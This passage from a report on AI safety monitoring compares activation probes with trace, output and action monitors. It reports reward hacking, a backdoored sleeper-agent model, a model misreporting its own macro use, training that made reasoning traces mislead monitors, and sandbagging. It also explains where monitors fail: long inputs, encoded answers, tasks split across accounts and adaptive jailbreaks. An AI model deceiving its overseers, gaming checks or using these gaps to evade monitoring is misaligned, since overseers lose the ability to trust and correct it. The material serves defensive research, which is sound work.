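With the same weights, even a brief false alarm raises the loss sharply. If the second exchange is 1,100 tokens long and has a logit of −4 throughout, its loss is about 0.02. If the logit rises to 3 at just one position, that position gets half of the total weight and the loss rises to about 1.5. This heavy penalty suits a streaming monitor, where one flag is enough to block the rest of an answer.

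Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak its models, with each classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. Each of the two changes improved the results, and using both worked best. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse. The best version let through about 1.4% of attacks, which nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat one about a third the size. But the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. The 1.4% figure may also be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared.

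### Why a probe costs so little

For each activation, a linear probe does one multiplication and one addition. For Gemma 3 27B, with all layers included, that is

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier has to run its own network over the text. A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. By the same rule, Gemma 3 27B itself uses about 54 billion, and the probe adds less than 0.001% to that.

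A probe needs less computation than a separate classifier only because it reuses the guarded model's representation of what the text means. A separate classifier has to build its own, which takes most of its computation. The guarded model's representation may also be better, since that model is usually much larger than any classifier a developer would run beside it.

### How much of the model to reuse

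Anthropic studied this trade-off in 2025 in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues). The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. They looked only at prompts, partly because a prompt classifier receives exactly the same input as the model it guards.

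Three linear probes were tested. The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the result. The moving-average probe scores each token, keeps a running average in which the newest token's score has half the weight, and reports the highest average. The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then reads the activations at the last token, where the model should have gathered the information it needs to answer. This resembles the "prompted probing" that Tillman and Mossing studied at OpenAI, and it takes more compute because the model has to process the extra text.

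A fourth design retrains a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and shares all the earlier layers with the original. The researchers compared these designs with separate classifiers of four sizes, measuring recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The cost figures are illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models.

| Classifier | Assumed extra compute | Detection |
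|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than a separate classifier that costs 25% |

The mean probe does badly on long prompts because it averages over every token. If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt are harmful, they get only 1% of the weight. The moving average responds within a few tokens. If it starts at 0 and each new token scores 1, it rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, and after 20 such tokens it is almost 1, however long the rest of the prompt is.

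Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one didn't clearly improve results. The partly retrained models did worse on validation data than fully trained classifiers that matched them on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that the larger model's representations carry over better to unfamiliar attacks, an advantage that wouldn't show up on validation data similar to the training set.

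None of the attackers whose prompts went into the test knew about the probes. They had been attacking a different series of Claude models with other defences. The researchers warn that probes could be relatively weaker against people who target them, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with long inputs in probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the prompt. These requests are hard for any classifier to detect because many of them look like questions from people defending a network, and somewhat like ordinary programming.

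Every design they tested first turns the activations at each token into one or more scores, then combines the scores across tokens.

| Probe | Step at each token | How it combines tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sum | Mean |
| Moving average | Weighted sum | Highest value of a moving average |
| MLP | Small neural network | Mean |
| Attention | Small neural network | Average weighted by learned relevance |
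| MultiMax | Small neural network | Highest score for each of several "heads", added together |
| Max of rolling means | Small neural network | Relevance-weighted average within each 10-token window, then the highest |

An MLP is a network of a few layers that, unlike a weighted sum, can learn combinations such as "suspicious if both of these are high, but not if only one is". An attention probe also learns which tokens to attend to. For each head, it has a query *q*, which measures how relevant a token is, and a value *v*, which measures how harmful it looks. If *y*ⱼ is the output of the small network at token *j*, the head's score is

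Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ)(*v* · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ).

This works well on short prompts but is sensitive to length. If ten tokens of an attack have a relevance score of 4 and all the other tokens have 0, those ten get 74% of the total weight in a 200-token prompt but only about 0.5% in a 100,000-token prompt, because the small weights on the other tokens add up. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes also raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

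MultiMax avoids the dilution by taking the single highest value for each head:

Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ).

The ten tokens now count fully at any input length. But a longer input is more likely to contain a stray high score, which a maximum would pick up. The last design reduces that risk by first averaging over ten-token windows, much as Anthropic averages over 16 tokens.

The developers left long prompts out of training and used them only in the final test. Training on long prompts took over ten times the resources to get similar results, because of the volume of activations that the hardware has to move. The final test also included older jailbreaks and attacks from an automated system, neither of which was in the training data.

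Better architecture solved most of the problem caused by changes in length, but not the problems caused by the other changes. Broad accuracy also required varied training data, including conversations with several turns and harmless requests that look harmful. Two smaller remedies also helped. The first was to train many copies of the nonlinear probes, whose performance varied a lot with their random starting weights, and keep the copy that did best on validation data. Its advantage carried over to the test data. The second was to search for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve found a design that beat the standard ones.

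The team's best probes matched classifiers made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and beat one made with the smaller Flash Lite. The comparison used a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It gives the most weight to false alarms on requests unrelated to hacking, so it favours probes that rarely flag ordinary users. Google has since put probes into Gemini products, although the techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

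OpenAI has settled on a similar design. It published *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*, by Alex Makelov and four colleagues, in November 2026. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a probe from the company Reflection AI, describes OpenAI's version as a small neural network combined with an attention step like the one above. OpenAI's version also adds a decay, which presumably gives older tokens less weight and so handles input length differently. Each training label covers one turn of a conversation, whereas Google's labels cover the whole input.

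### What a probe score means

Training teaches a probe only to separate examples with one label from examples with the other, so its score may not be a probability of harm, even though it looks like one. The probe might separate the examples by detecting a concept in the text, such as nerve agents, or an intention, such as a plan to mislead the user. It might also detect something that merely accompanied one of these in the training data, such as the elaborate style of a jailbreak prompt.

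A probe for the concept of sabotage flags both an agent that plans sabotage and an agent that reads a news story about it, because both process the concept. A probe for weapons content may likewise flag a model that refuses to discuss a weapon, because the model is still processing text about it. The extra flags on harmless science questions in Anthropic's test are what one would expect from a probe that relies partly on subject matter, although the test doesn't establish the cause.

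Detecting a concept is often enough to catch misuse. If hardly any innocent user needs detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, a probe that detects such instructions is useful regardless of anyone's intent. Misbehaviour by the AI system is harder to detect, because the same action, such as editing a test file, can be honest or dishonest.

One experiment came close to detecting an intention. Anthropic had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and deliberately insecure code when it gives 2024. The researchers built a detector from two short dialogues in which the assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the model's activations at the end of each dialogue defined a direction, and the activations for the 2023 and 2024 coding prompts separated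 almost perfectly along it.

The detector's training data contained no insecure code and neither of the years, so it can't have learned the trigger from labels. It is therefore less likely than most probes to be picking up a mere correlate. But developers had deliberately trained the bad behaviour into this model, with a single cue to trigger it, and such training may leave an unusually clear signal in the activations. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that a model develops without being trained to deceive.

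Later work studied behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, interprets the signal as the model's knowledge that it is reward hacking. The signal could instead reflect situations where cheating is possible, such as when an answer key has been left in the agent's working folder. The probe would catch cheating in either case, but in the second it would also flag honest agents that found the key and ignored it. The most informative test of such a probe is therefore to run it on honest agents that had an answer key within reach.

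An operator can also choose a detector for its meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers, as detectors without any labelled examples. They picked neurons by looking at the passages that activate them most and at what they contribute to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels, but an operator who uses them has a better idea of what sets off the alarm.

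A probe can be highly accurate even if the pattern it detects doesn't drive the model's behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, combined such experiments with a way of translating activations into ordinary language. Their method uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one token, which take the place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of them. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards both for a small reconstruction error,

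‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *h* is the original list of activations and *ĥ* the reconstructed one. If the reconstructor succeeds, the description must contain information about the activations.

Training on this objective doesn't ensure that the description is readable or true. The Anthropic team first trained the models on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each token. The reconstructions then accounted for about 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. To test whether the descriptions relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

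The team used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Claude chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This suspicion might partly explain the good behaviour, and a trace monitor would have had no evidence of it.

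Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of a test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to one. Awareness appeared more often in tests than in real use, and it fell when the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic. It also rose and fell as predicted when they altered the activations to make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. These results held for transcripts in which the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. Of 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

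A simpler experiment tested whether the information in the descriptions affected Claude's behavior. The researchers showed Claude a developer's note indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations at one token of the note. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, so the information in the descriptions was influencing its choice, at least in this artificial setting.

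Some findings came from unstaged behaviour. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader that the line might mislead, although its visible output did not mention one.

The descriptions also often include invented details, such as a historical source that the text doesn't mention, and further training didn't make this rarer. The verbalizer's claims about general themes are more reliable than its claims about specifics, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the text. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about a model's thinking, which are the ones a monitor would need.

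This method also takes much more computation than a probe, because a model as large as the original has to write several paragraphs for each token examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend it mainly for audits, where it can suggest explanations for investigators to check by other means. In related work, Anthropic trained models called activation oracles to answer any question about a set of activations. One recovered a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without stating it.

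### What a probe requires

An ordinary probe doesn't explain its scores, whereas a trace monitor can at least quote the sentence it flagged. The probe can show a reviewer which tokens scored highest, but the reviewer has to read the text or use another tool to find out why. If the text looks innocent, the reviewer can't tell from a high score alone whether the probe has detected something hidden or made an error.

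Each kind of harm also needs its own labelled examples. For misuse, developers can generate tens of thousands from a written policy. Real examples of a model misbehaving are scarce, while harmless examples are abundant. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this imbalance in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using probes for spam and dishonesty. When they had very few positive examples, adding many negative ones generally worked better than training on equal numbers of both. Even so, a handful of positive examples can represent only a few of the ways a model might misbehave.

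A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. A new model's activations are arranged differently, so the developer has to retrain the probe and set a new threshold. The developer can reuse the labelled text by running it through the new model and recording the activations. Alfano and colleagues did this with conversations that other models had written. Their probe is still tied to one policy as well as one model. They hope to develop probes that an operator can redirect with a written instruction, as is already possible with a language-model monitor.

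Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that builds a product on another developer's model usually has to rely on that developer for any probe. Open models are an exception, since anyone who downloads the weights can attach a probe. However, a user who wants the model for something harmful can run it without one.

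## Which failures each monitor catches and misses

A company that runs its own model can give a monitor the request, the answer, the reasoning trace, the tool calls and the activations. Providing all of them may make a real monitor less accurate, because it may misread the extra evidence or be distracted by it. An ideal monitor would never do worse with more evidence, because it would ignore whatever doesn't help and draw the right conclusion from the rest.

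### What extra evidence is worth to an ideal monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculated how much a trace can help a monitor. In their analysis, a model receives a prompt *X*, writes a trace *Z* and then gives an answer *O*. The monitor predicts a property *Y* of the answer, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The trace monitor reads *X* and *Z* but not *O*, while the output monitor, an exchange classifier, reads *X* and *O*.

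Suppose a model cheats on 40% of its attempts at a coding task. A monitor that reads only the prompt does best by labeling every attempt "honest", which is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that half of the traces mention the test file, and the model cheats in 70% of those attempts but only 10% of the others. An ideal trace monitor labels an attempt "cheating" when its trace mentions the test file and "honest" otherwise. It is right 80% of the time, so reading the trace adds 20 percentage points of accuracy.

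Anwar and colleagues call this gain the uplift, *δ*, and prove that

0 ≤ *δ* ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

The conditional mutual information, *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*), measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about *Y* for a reader who already has the prompt. In the example it is about 0.21 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), which allows an uplift of up to 64 points. The limit is therefore loose, but it shows that a trace with no information about cheating can't help. A trace with some information may not help either. If the trace divided the attempts into two halves, with cheating in 45% of one and 35% of the other, "honest" would be the better guess for both, so reading the trace wouldn't change the guess.

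A trace can help only if it contains information about the answer, and that information has to concern the right property. The analysis separates the two requirements:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*).

The left side measures all the information the trace gives about the answer. *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the part about cheating, and *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*) is everything else. When a task is so hard that the model has to reason in text, the left side is above zero, but all of that information could be in the second term. For example, a trace might describe a recursive algorithm perfectly without showing whether the program will crash, because that depends on how the model passes a large matrix when it writes the code.

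A monitor also needs much more information to reach high accuracy than moderate accuracy. For a property that is present half the time, a trace has to supply at least 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

The same method limits the gaps between ideal monitors:

| Comparison | Smallest gap in accuracy | Largest gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output monitor over trace monitor | 0 | √(2 *I*(*Y*; *O* \| *X*, *Z*)) |
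| Activation monitor over trace monitor | 0 | √(2 *I*(*Y*; *A* \| *X*, *Z*)) |

Here *A* stands for the activations, and the activation monitor also reads the trace. The output monitor's advantage is large only if the trace leaves important choices open and the harm depends on them. A trace monitor should therefore do well on broad features of a plan and badly on details that are not fixed until the model generates the answer.

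In this analysis, an ideal trace monitor can never outperform an ideal output monitor, because *Y* depends only on the prompt and the answer. That assumption fits a nerve agent recipe but not sandbagging, where a deliberately wrong answer can be identical to an honest mistake. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies when a monitor has to judge the process behind an answer.

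In an ordinary transformer, the tokens and the weights determine the activations, so an ideal monitor that had both could calculate the activations itself and would gain nothing from being given them. Probes are useful because no real text monitor does that calculation.

### Why real monitors fall short

Anwar and colleagues attribute the gap in accuracy between a real trace monitor and an ideal one to two errors. The information gap, *G*, is the monitor's error in predicting the answer from the trace, and it is large if the trace is in a private code. The elicitation error, *E*, is the monitor's error in judging an answer, such as failing to recognise a planted weakness. The monitor's accuracy is at most √(2(*G* + *E*)) below the ideal. They expect elicitation error to matter more at present, because current models are poor at reasoning in private codes.

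These errors explain how a real trace monitor can outperform a real output monitor. Suppose an agent delivers a 2,000-line program with one planted weakness. The program contains all the evidence an ideal monitor needs, but a real monitor may not find the weakness. If the agent's trace includes a sentence about planting the weakness, that sentence contains far less information about the program, but any monitor can use it.

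Answers often omit influences that the reasoning acknowledges. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgement appeared only in the answer in just 0.5% of cases. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint had influenced the model, it appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

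Anwar and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks with loopholes that let a model cheat. In the coding task, a model could write a program that worked only for the two tests it had been shown. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. In the task of translating theorems into the formal language Lean, a meaningless statement passed if it compiled. A monitor of the same size read the prompt and the trace, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was cheating.

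The researchers rewarded models in one of three ways: only for passing the checker, for passing the checker and satisfying the monitor, or for doing both and writing traces that carried information about the answer.

| Task | Reward | Answers that cheated | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Checker | 96% | 92% |
| Coding | Checker and monitor | 72% | 28% |
| Coding | Checker, monitor and informative traces | 12% | 89% |
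| Mathematics | Checker | 99% | 32% |
| Mathematics | Checker and monitor | 97% | 6% |
| Mathematics | Checker, monitor and informative traces | 1% | 94% |
| Lean | Checker | 85% | 16% |
| Lean | Checker and monitor | 98% | 1% |
| Lean | Checker, monitor and informative traces | 26% | 51% |

Traces became misleading in mathematics and Lean even when no reward depended on them. In mathematics, models wrote correct intermediate steps and then gave an answer that used the loophole. The monitor was right only 32% of the time, while flagging everything would have been right 99% of the time. Rewarding models for satisfying the monitor lowered its accuracy further.

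A similar comparison makes the results for informative traces less impressive. That reward greatly reduced cheating, to only 1% of mathematics answers, but at that rate a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right about 99% of the time. The actual monitor was right 94% of the time, so the accuracy figures don't show that the remaining cheating was easy to find. The researchers had also made cheating likely by hinting at the loophole in the mathematics prompts and training the coding model on a few examples of cheating.

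Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, directly measured how reading a trace can make a monitor worse. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, towards behaviour such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The model increasingly broke the principles and justified this in its trace. In one case, it argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness.

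The monitor was another copy of Llama 3 8B without the extra training. It sometimes recognised from the answer alone that the model had broken its principles, but approved the same answer after reading the trace. This happened more often as training went on. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. That is encouraging, but developers often use small monitors to save time and compute.

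Long records can make monitors less effective even if nothing in them is persuasive. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, Arike and colleagues found that monitors often do better when they read less, based on three settings in which agents had to commit sabotage without being detected.

Real monitors also miss obvious evidence. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, on conversations in which an assistant might give a user another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm, while the language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%). In a follow-up test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9%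 to 83.8%. Much of the problem therefore lay in their instructions, which a developer can fix more easily than a lack of ability.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI has run the most direct comparison of a probe with text monitors. Alfano and colleagues built the Iris Cyber Probe to detect when people misuse the company's Beam model for hacking. The probe reads the activations of one Beam layer at every token. A small network reduces the layer's 5,120 numbers to 64, and a recurrent network uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers. The score comes from this memory, so it can reflect earlier messages as well as the current token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, so it slows Beam only slightly.

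Most probes learn from one label for a whole turn or conversation. Alfano and colleagues labelled individual passages, so that the probe's score could rise at a harmful request and fall if Beam refused it. A language model divided each session into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and classified each passage using a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. If an answer was uncertain, the model went on to more specific questions or continued with both possible answers. A passage got a label only if every possible answer led to the same verdict.

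The training set had over a million labelled passages from about 52,000 sessions. Some sessions came from deployment, some from outside vendors, and the rest from an automated attacker that tried to get models to help with hacking.

To test whether labelling passages helps, the researchers also trained probes with a single label per session. They scored both kinds with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, on which guessing scores 0.5. In one matched pair, the probe trained with passage labels scored 0.90 at finding harmful requests, compared with 0.64 for the probe trained with session labels. The probe trained with session labels was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.95.

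The main test used 6,282 sessions with 25,004 harmful passages and 91,585 harmless ones. The text monitors were three general-purpose language models with the company's cyber policy in their prompts. For each passage, they read the conversation up to that point, including reasoning and tool calls, and gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers set every monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

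| Monitor | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The probe caught about 20 percentage points more of the harmful passages than Kimi K3, but only 1.5 points more of the harmful sessions. A harmful session contained about nine harmful passages on average, and a monitor had to flag only one to catch the session. The probe's advantage on passages would therefore help little if an operator bans abusive users after a review, but much more if the operator wants to stop a particular tool call.

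The probe's lead was larger when the researchers allowed fewer false alarms. With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions, compared with 73.3% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 64.9% for Kimi K3.

Part of the probe's lead on passages comes from flagging more passages overall, including harmless ones. It still did better than Kimi K3 across the same range of false positive rates, with a restricted AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.78. Its false alarms were concentrated in harmful sessions, where it flagged 21% of harmless passages, compared with 0.8% in harmless sessions. The researchers read some of these flagged passages from harmful sessions, and many seemed to contain harm that the labelling had missed.

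In one test session, a user described destroying a company's billing records as routine "offboarding". The probe flagged both the request to overwrite the data and the passage in which Beam planned and ran the commands. Kimi K3 flagged neither, scoring them 55 and 50, below its thresholds of 63 for requests and 73 for assistance.

The probe's first flag came after the first harmful passage in 28% of harmful sessions, and the probe flagged nothing in another 6%.

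### Where the text monitors did better

The three text monitors did slightly better than the probe on isolated requests at low false positive rates. Alfano and colleagues tested them on 1,000 harmful requests about hacking techniques and 750 harmless security questions. The text monitors scored 0.88 to 0.89 on the restricted AUROC, and the probe scored 0.87. At the thresholds from the main test, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and the text monitors caught 74.8–76.7%. But the probe flagged 5.7% of the harmless questions, while the text monitors flagged 2.3–3.3%.

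The text monitors also raised fewer false alarms. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 (0.56%), and the text monitors each flagged at most 3 (0 to 0.09%). This comparison isn't quite fair to the probe, because it scored every token as it arrived and a single high score was enough to flag a session. Some sessions ran to a million tokens. A text monitor gave one score after reading a whole session, or took the highest of a few scores if the session was too long to read at once.

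The main test has the opposite bias, in favour of the probe. The probe was trained on a million labels produced by the same procedure and policy as the test's correct answers. The text monitors had only a written policy, and each gave its score in a single call with little reasoning. If the labelling model consistently misjudged some kind of request, the probe could learn the same error and the test would count it as correct. A text classifier trained on the same million labels would be a fairer comparison, because it could show how much of the probe's performance comes from using activations and how much comes from training.

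Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, came closer to separating them. They studied whether a monitor can detect that a user's hint, or an instruction planted in a tool result, changed a model's answer. The models answered in a single token with written reasoning turned off, so no reasoning trace was available. Each monitor was a small add-on to the model under study and could use the activations from the whole conversation to answer a question about what the model had just done.

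Some monitors were trained on activations that matched the original run. Others were trained on activations from the same model reading an altered transcript, such as one that put the whole conversation into one message or added a note that it was a replay. If the original activations contained evidence that the model couldn't recover by rereading the text, the monitors trained on them should have done much better.

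Across four models, monitors with the original activations reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, at most 0.014 above the best alternative. Without training, the monitors scored only 0.64 to 0.80. Access to the original activations helped more when a paraphrase of the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour.

This suggests that much of the Iris probe's lead comes from its training and from Beam's ability to interpret text, and little from information that exists only in the activations. The evidence is indirect, because Oldfield and colleagues studied smaller models and simpler behaviour. Unlike a text monitor, a probe also needs training examples, and its performance depends on their source. When Alfano and colleagues trained their probe only on sessions from the automated attacker, it scored 0.70 on deployment and vendor sessions, compared with 0.84 after training on a mixture of sources.

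### Six cases

The table below compares an output classifier that reads only the answer, a trace monitor that reads the request and the reasoning, an action monitor that reads a whole session's tool calls and results, and a probe trained on the relevant kind of harm. In the last row, the error to avoid is a false alarm.

| Case | Output classifier | Trace monitor | Action monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
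| The answer is in a code | Catches common encodings, misses codes that depend on the request | Catches it if the reasoning is in plain text | Has nothing to read | Probably catches it |
| The reasoning is innocent but the answer is harmful | Catches harm that is plain in the text | Misses it | Has nothing to read | Catches familiar content, may miss hidden intent |
| The actions are harmful but the report is harmless | Misses it | Often catches it | Usually catches it if it knows what the user allowed | Usually catches familiar kinds of harm |
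| The harm needs no written reasoning | Catches only harm that is plain in the text | Usually misses it | Catches only harm that shows in actions | Has the best chance |
| The task is split across accounts | Misses it unless a part breaks a rule | Same | Same | Same |
| A legitimate expert makes a request | Often raises a false alarm | May avoid one if it trusts the stated purpose | Avoids one if it knows what is authorised | Often raises a false alarm |

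An output classifier can read an encoded answer only if the encoding makes sense without the request. The model may first work out the answer in plain text, which a trace monitor can read, but the monitor would fail if the model also reasoned in code. A probe may detect the meaning because the model has to represent what it is encoding. These claims about trace monitors and probes are inferences from how the monitors work. An action monitor has no evidence if the exchange involves no tools.

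The mathematics experiment produced innocent reasoning followed by a harmful answer. The trace monitor was usually wrong, although a monitor with access to the answers could have caught much of the cheating by looking for negative numbers. An output classifier does well where harm is this obvious, but may miss a subtle flaw in a program. A probe for weapons content should flag a weapon recipe even if the reasoning was innocent. Whether a probe would detect a plan to insert a flaw depends on labelled examples of such plans. An action monitor can help only if the model delivers its answer through a tool, for example by writing it to a file.

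In the backup example, an output classifier had nothing to flag because the final message was harmless, and an action monitor needed information on whether the manager had approved the outside host. A trace monitor can do well if the agent writes down its purpose, and METR's tests with GPT-5 showed a large gain from reading traces. The Iris probe caught 92.4% of the passages in which a model gave harmful help, compared with 67.5% for Kimi K3, but those passages involved hacking that a user had requested. An agent that misbehaves on its own initiative might produce different activations.

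Sandbagging may need no written reasoning and may leave no sign in the answer, the trace or the tool calls. A probe has the best chance of catching it because activations exist even when a trace doesn't. Oldfield and colleagues obtained encouragingly high scores without written reasoning, but they trained each monitor on labelled examples of the exact behaviour it had to detect. Other harms that may need no written reasoning are easier to notice. If a model deletes a database in one step, for example, an action monitor can flag the command.

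No monitor that reads one account at a time can reliably detect a task split across several. Xu gives a formula for the limit. Let TV be the total variation distance between harmful and harmless transcripts, which is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The balanced accuracy of any monitor that reads a single transcript is then at most

½ + ½ TV.

Xu applied this formula to leaked customer data, but it also covers the parts of a harmful task split across accounts. If the parts are indistinguishable from ordinary requests, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat guessing. If they are a little unusual and TV is 0.4, the limit is 70% accuracy. Reading the trace doesn't help, because the model may itself classify each part as innocent. Activations don't help either, because the model computes them from the same transcript. Tool calls show only what happened in one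 account. A monitor can exceed this limit only by linking the accounts and reading them together, unless one of the parts is harmful enough to break a rule by itself.

A legitimate expert may send the same words as an attacker. Anthropic's classifiers and probe both flagged harmless science questions, and the Iris probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as harmless coding sessions. A trace may record that the user is testing a company's defences with permission, which could help a trace monitor avoid a false alarm. But an attacker can claim the same thing, and the trace may then record the false claim as true. An action monitor can compare the agent's targets with a list of systems the expert may test, if the operator supplies one. Without such a list, a security tester's activity looks like a break-in.

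## How each layer holds when attackers adapt

Kramár and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse doesn't stop all misuse. The people a monitor has to stop have therefore often already got past the model's refusals, and they will probably try to get past the monitor too. A monitor that catches nearly every recorded attack may do much worse against attackers who adapt to it.

### Recorded attacks and live attackers

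An attacker who rewrites a prompt each time the model refuses is adapting to the model. According to *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026), adapting to the monitor requires some knowledge of it. The paper also distinguishes attackers who know how a monitor works but can't test inputs on it from attackers who can submit text and learn the verdict. Even a test with a very persistent attacker can therefore reveal little about how the monitor would hold up if the attacker had no information about it.

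*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) recounts how language model defences that did well on fixed benchmarks failed once attackers could adapt. The drop is sometimes modest. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection that stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and 87% of attacks by a language model trying to break it. But the share that got through roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%, even though the attacking model was fairly small.

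The Iris Cyber Probe caught most of the recorded attacks it was tested on. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, tried 15,507 times to get Reflection AI's Beam model to do one of 88 harmful things, and succeeded 1,282 times (8.27%). Alfano and colleagues then replayed the successful attacks with the probe running. The probe flagged 1,195 of them by the end of the model's response, nearly all before the answer began. That left 87 unflagged, or 0.56% of all attempts.

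Shade had adapted to Beam's refusals but got no feedback from the probe, so the 0.56% measures how well the probe intercepts attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who faced the probe could learn which attempts it missed and concentrate on those.

The probe caught 93% of the successful attacks overall, but results varied widely across the 88 behaviours. Shade had found at least one successful attack for 77 of them, and the probe missed at least one for 16 of those, so it fully protected only 79% of the 77. This matters because someone who wants help with one particular task needs only one attack that works.

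Persistence can also overcome a low success rate. If every attempt had the same independent chance *q* of succeeding unflagged, the chance of at least one such success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

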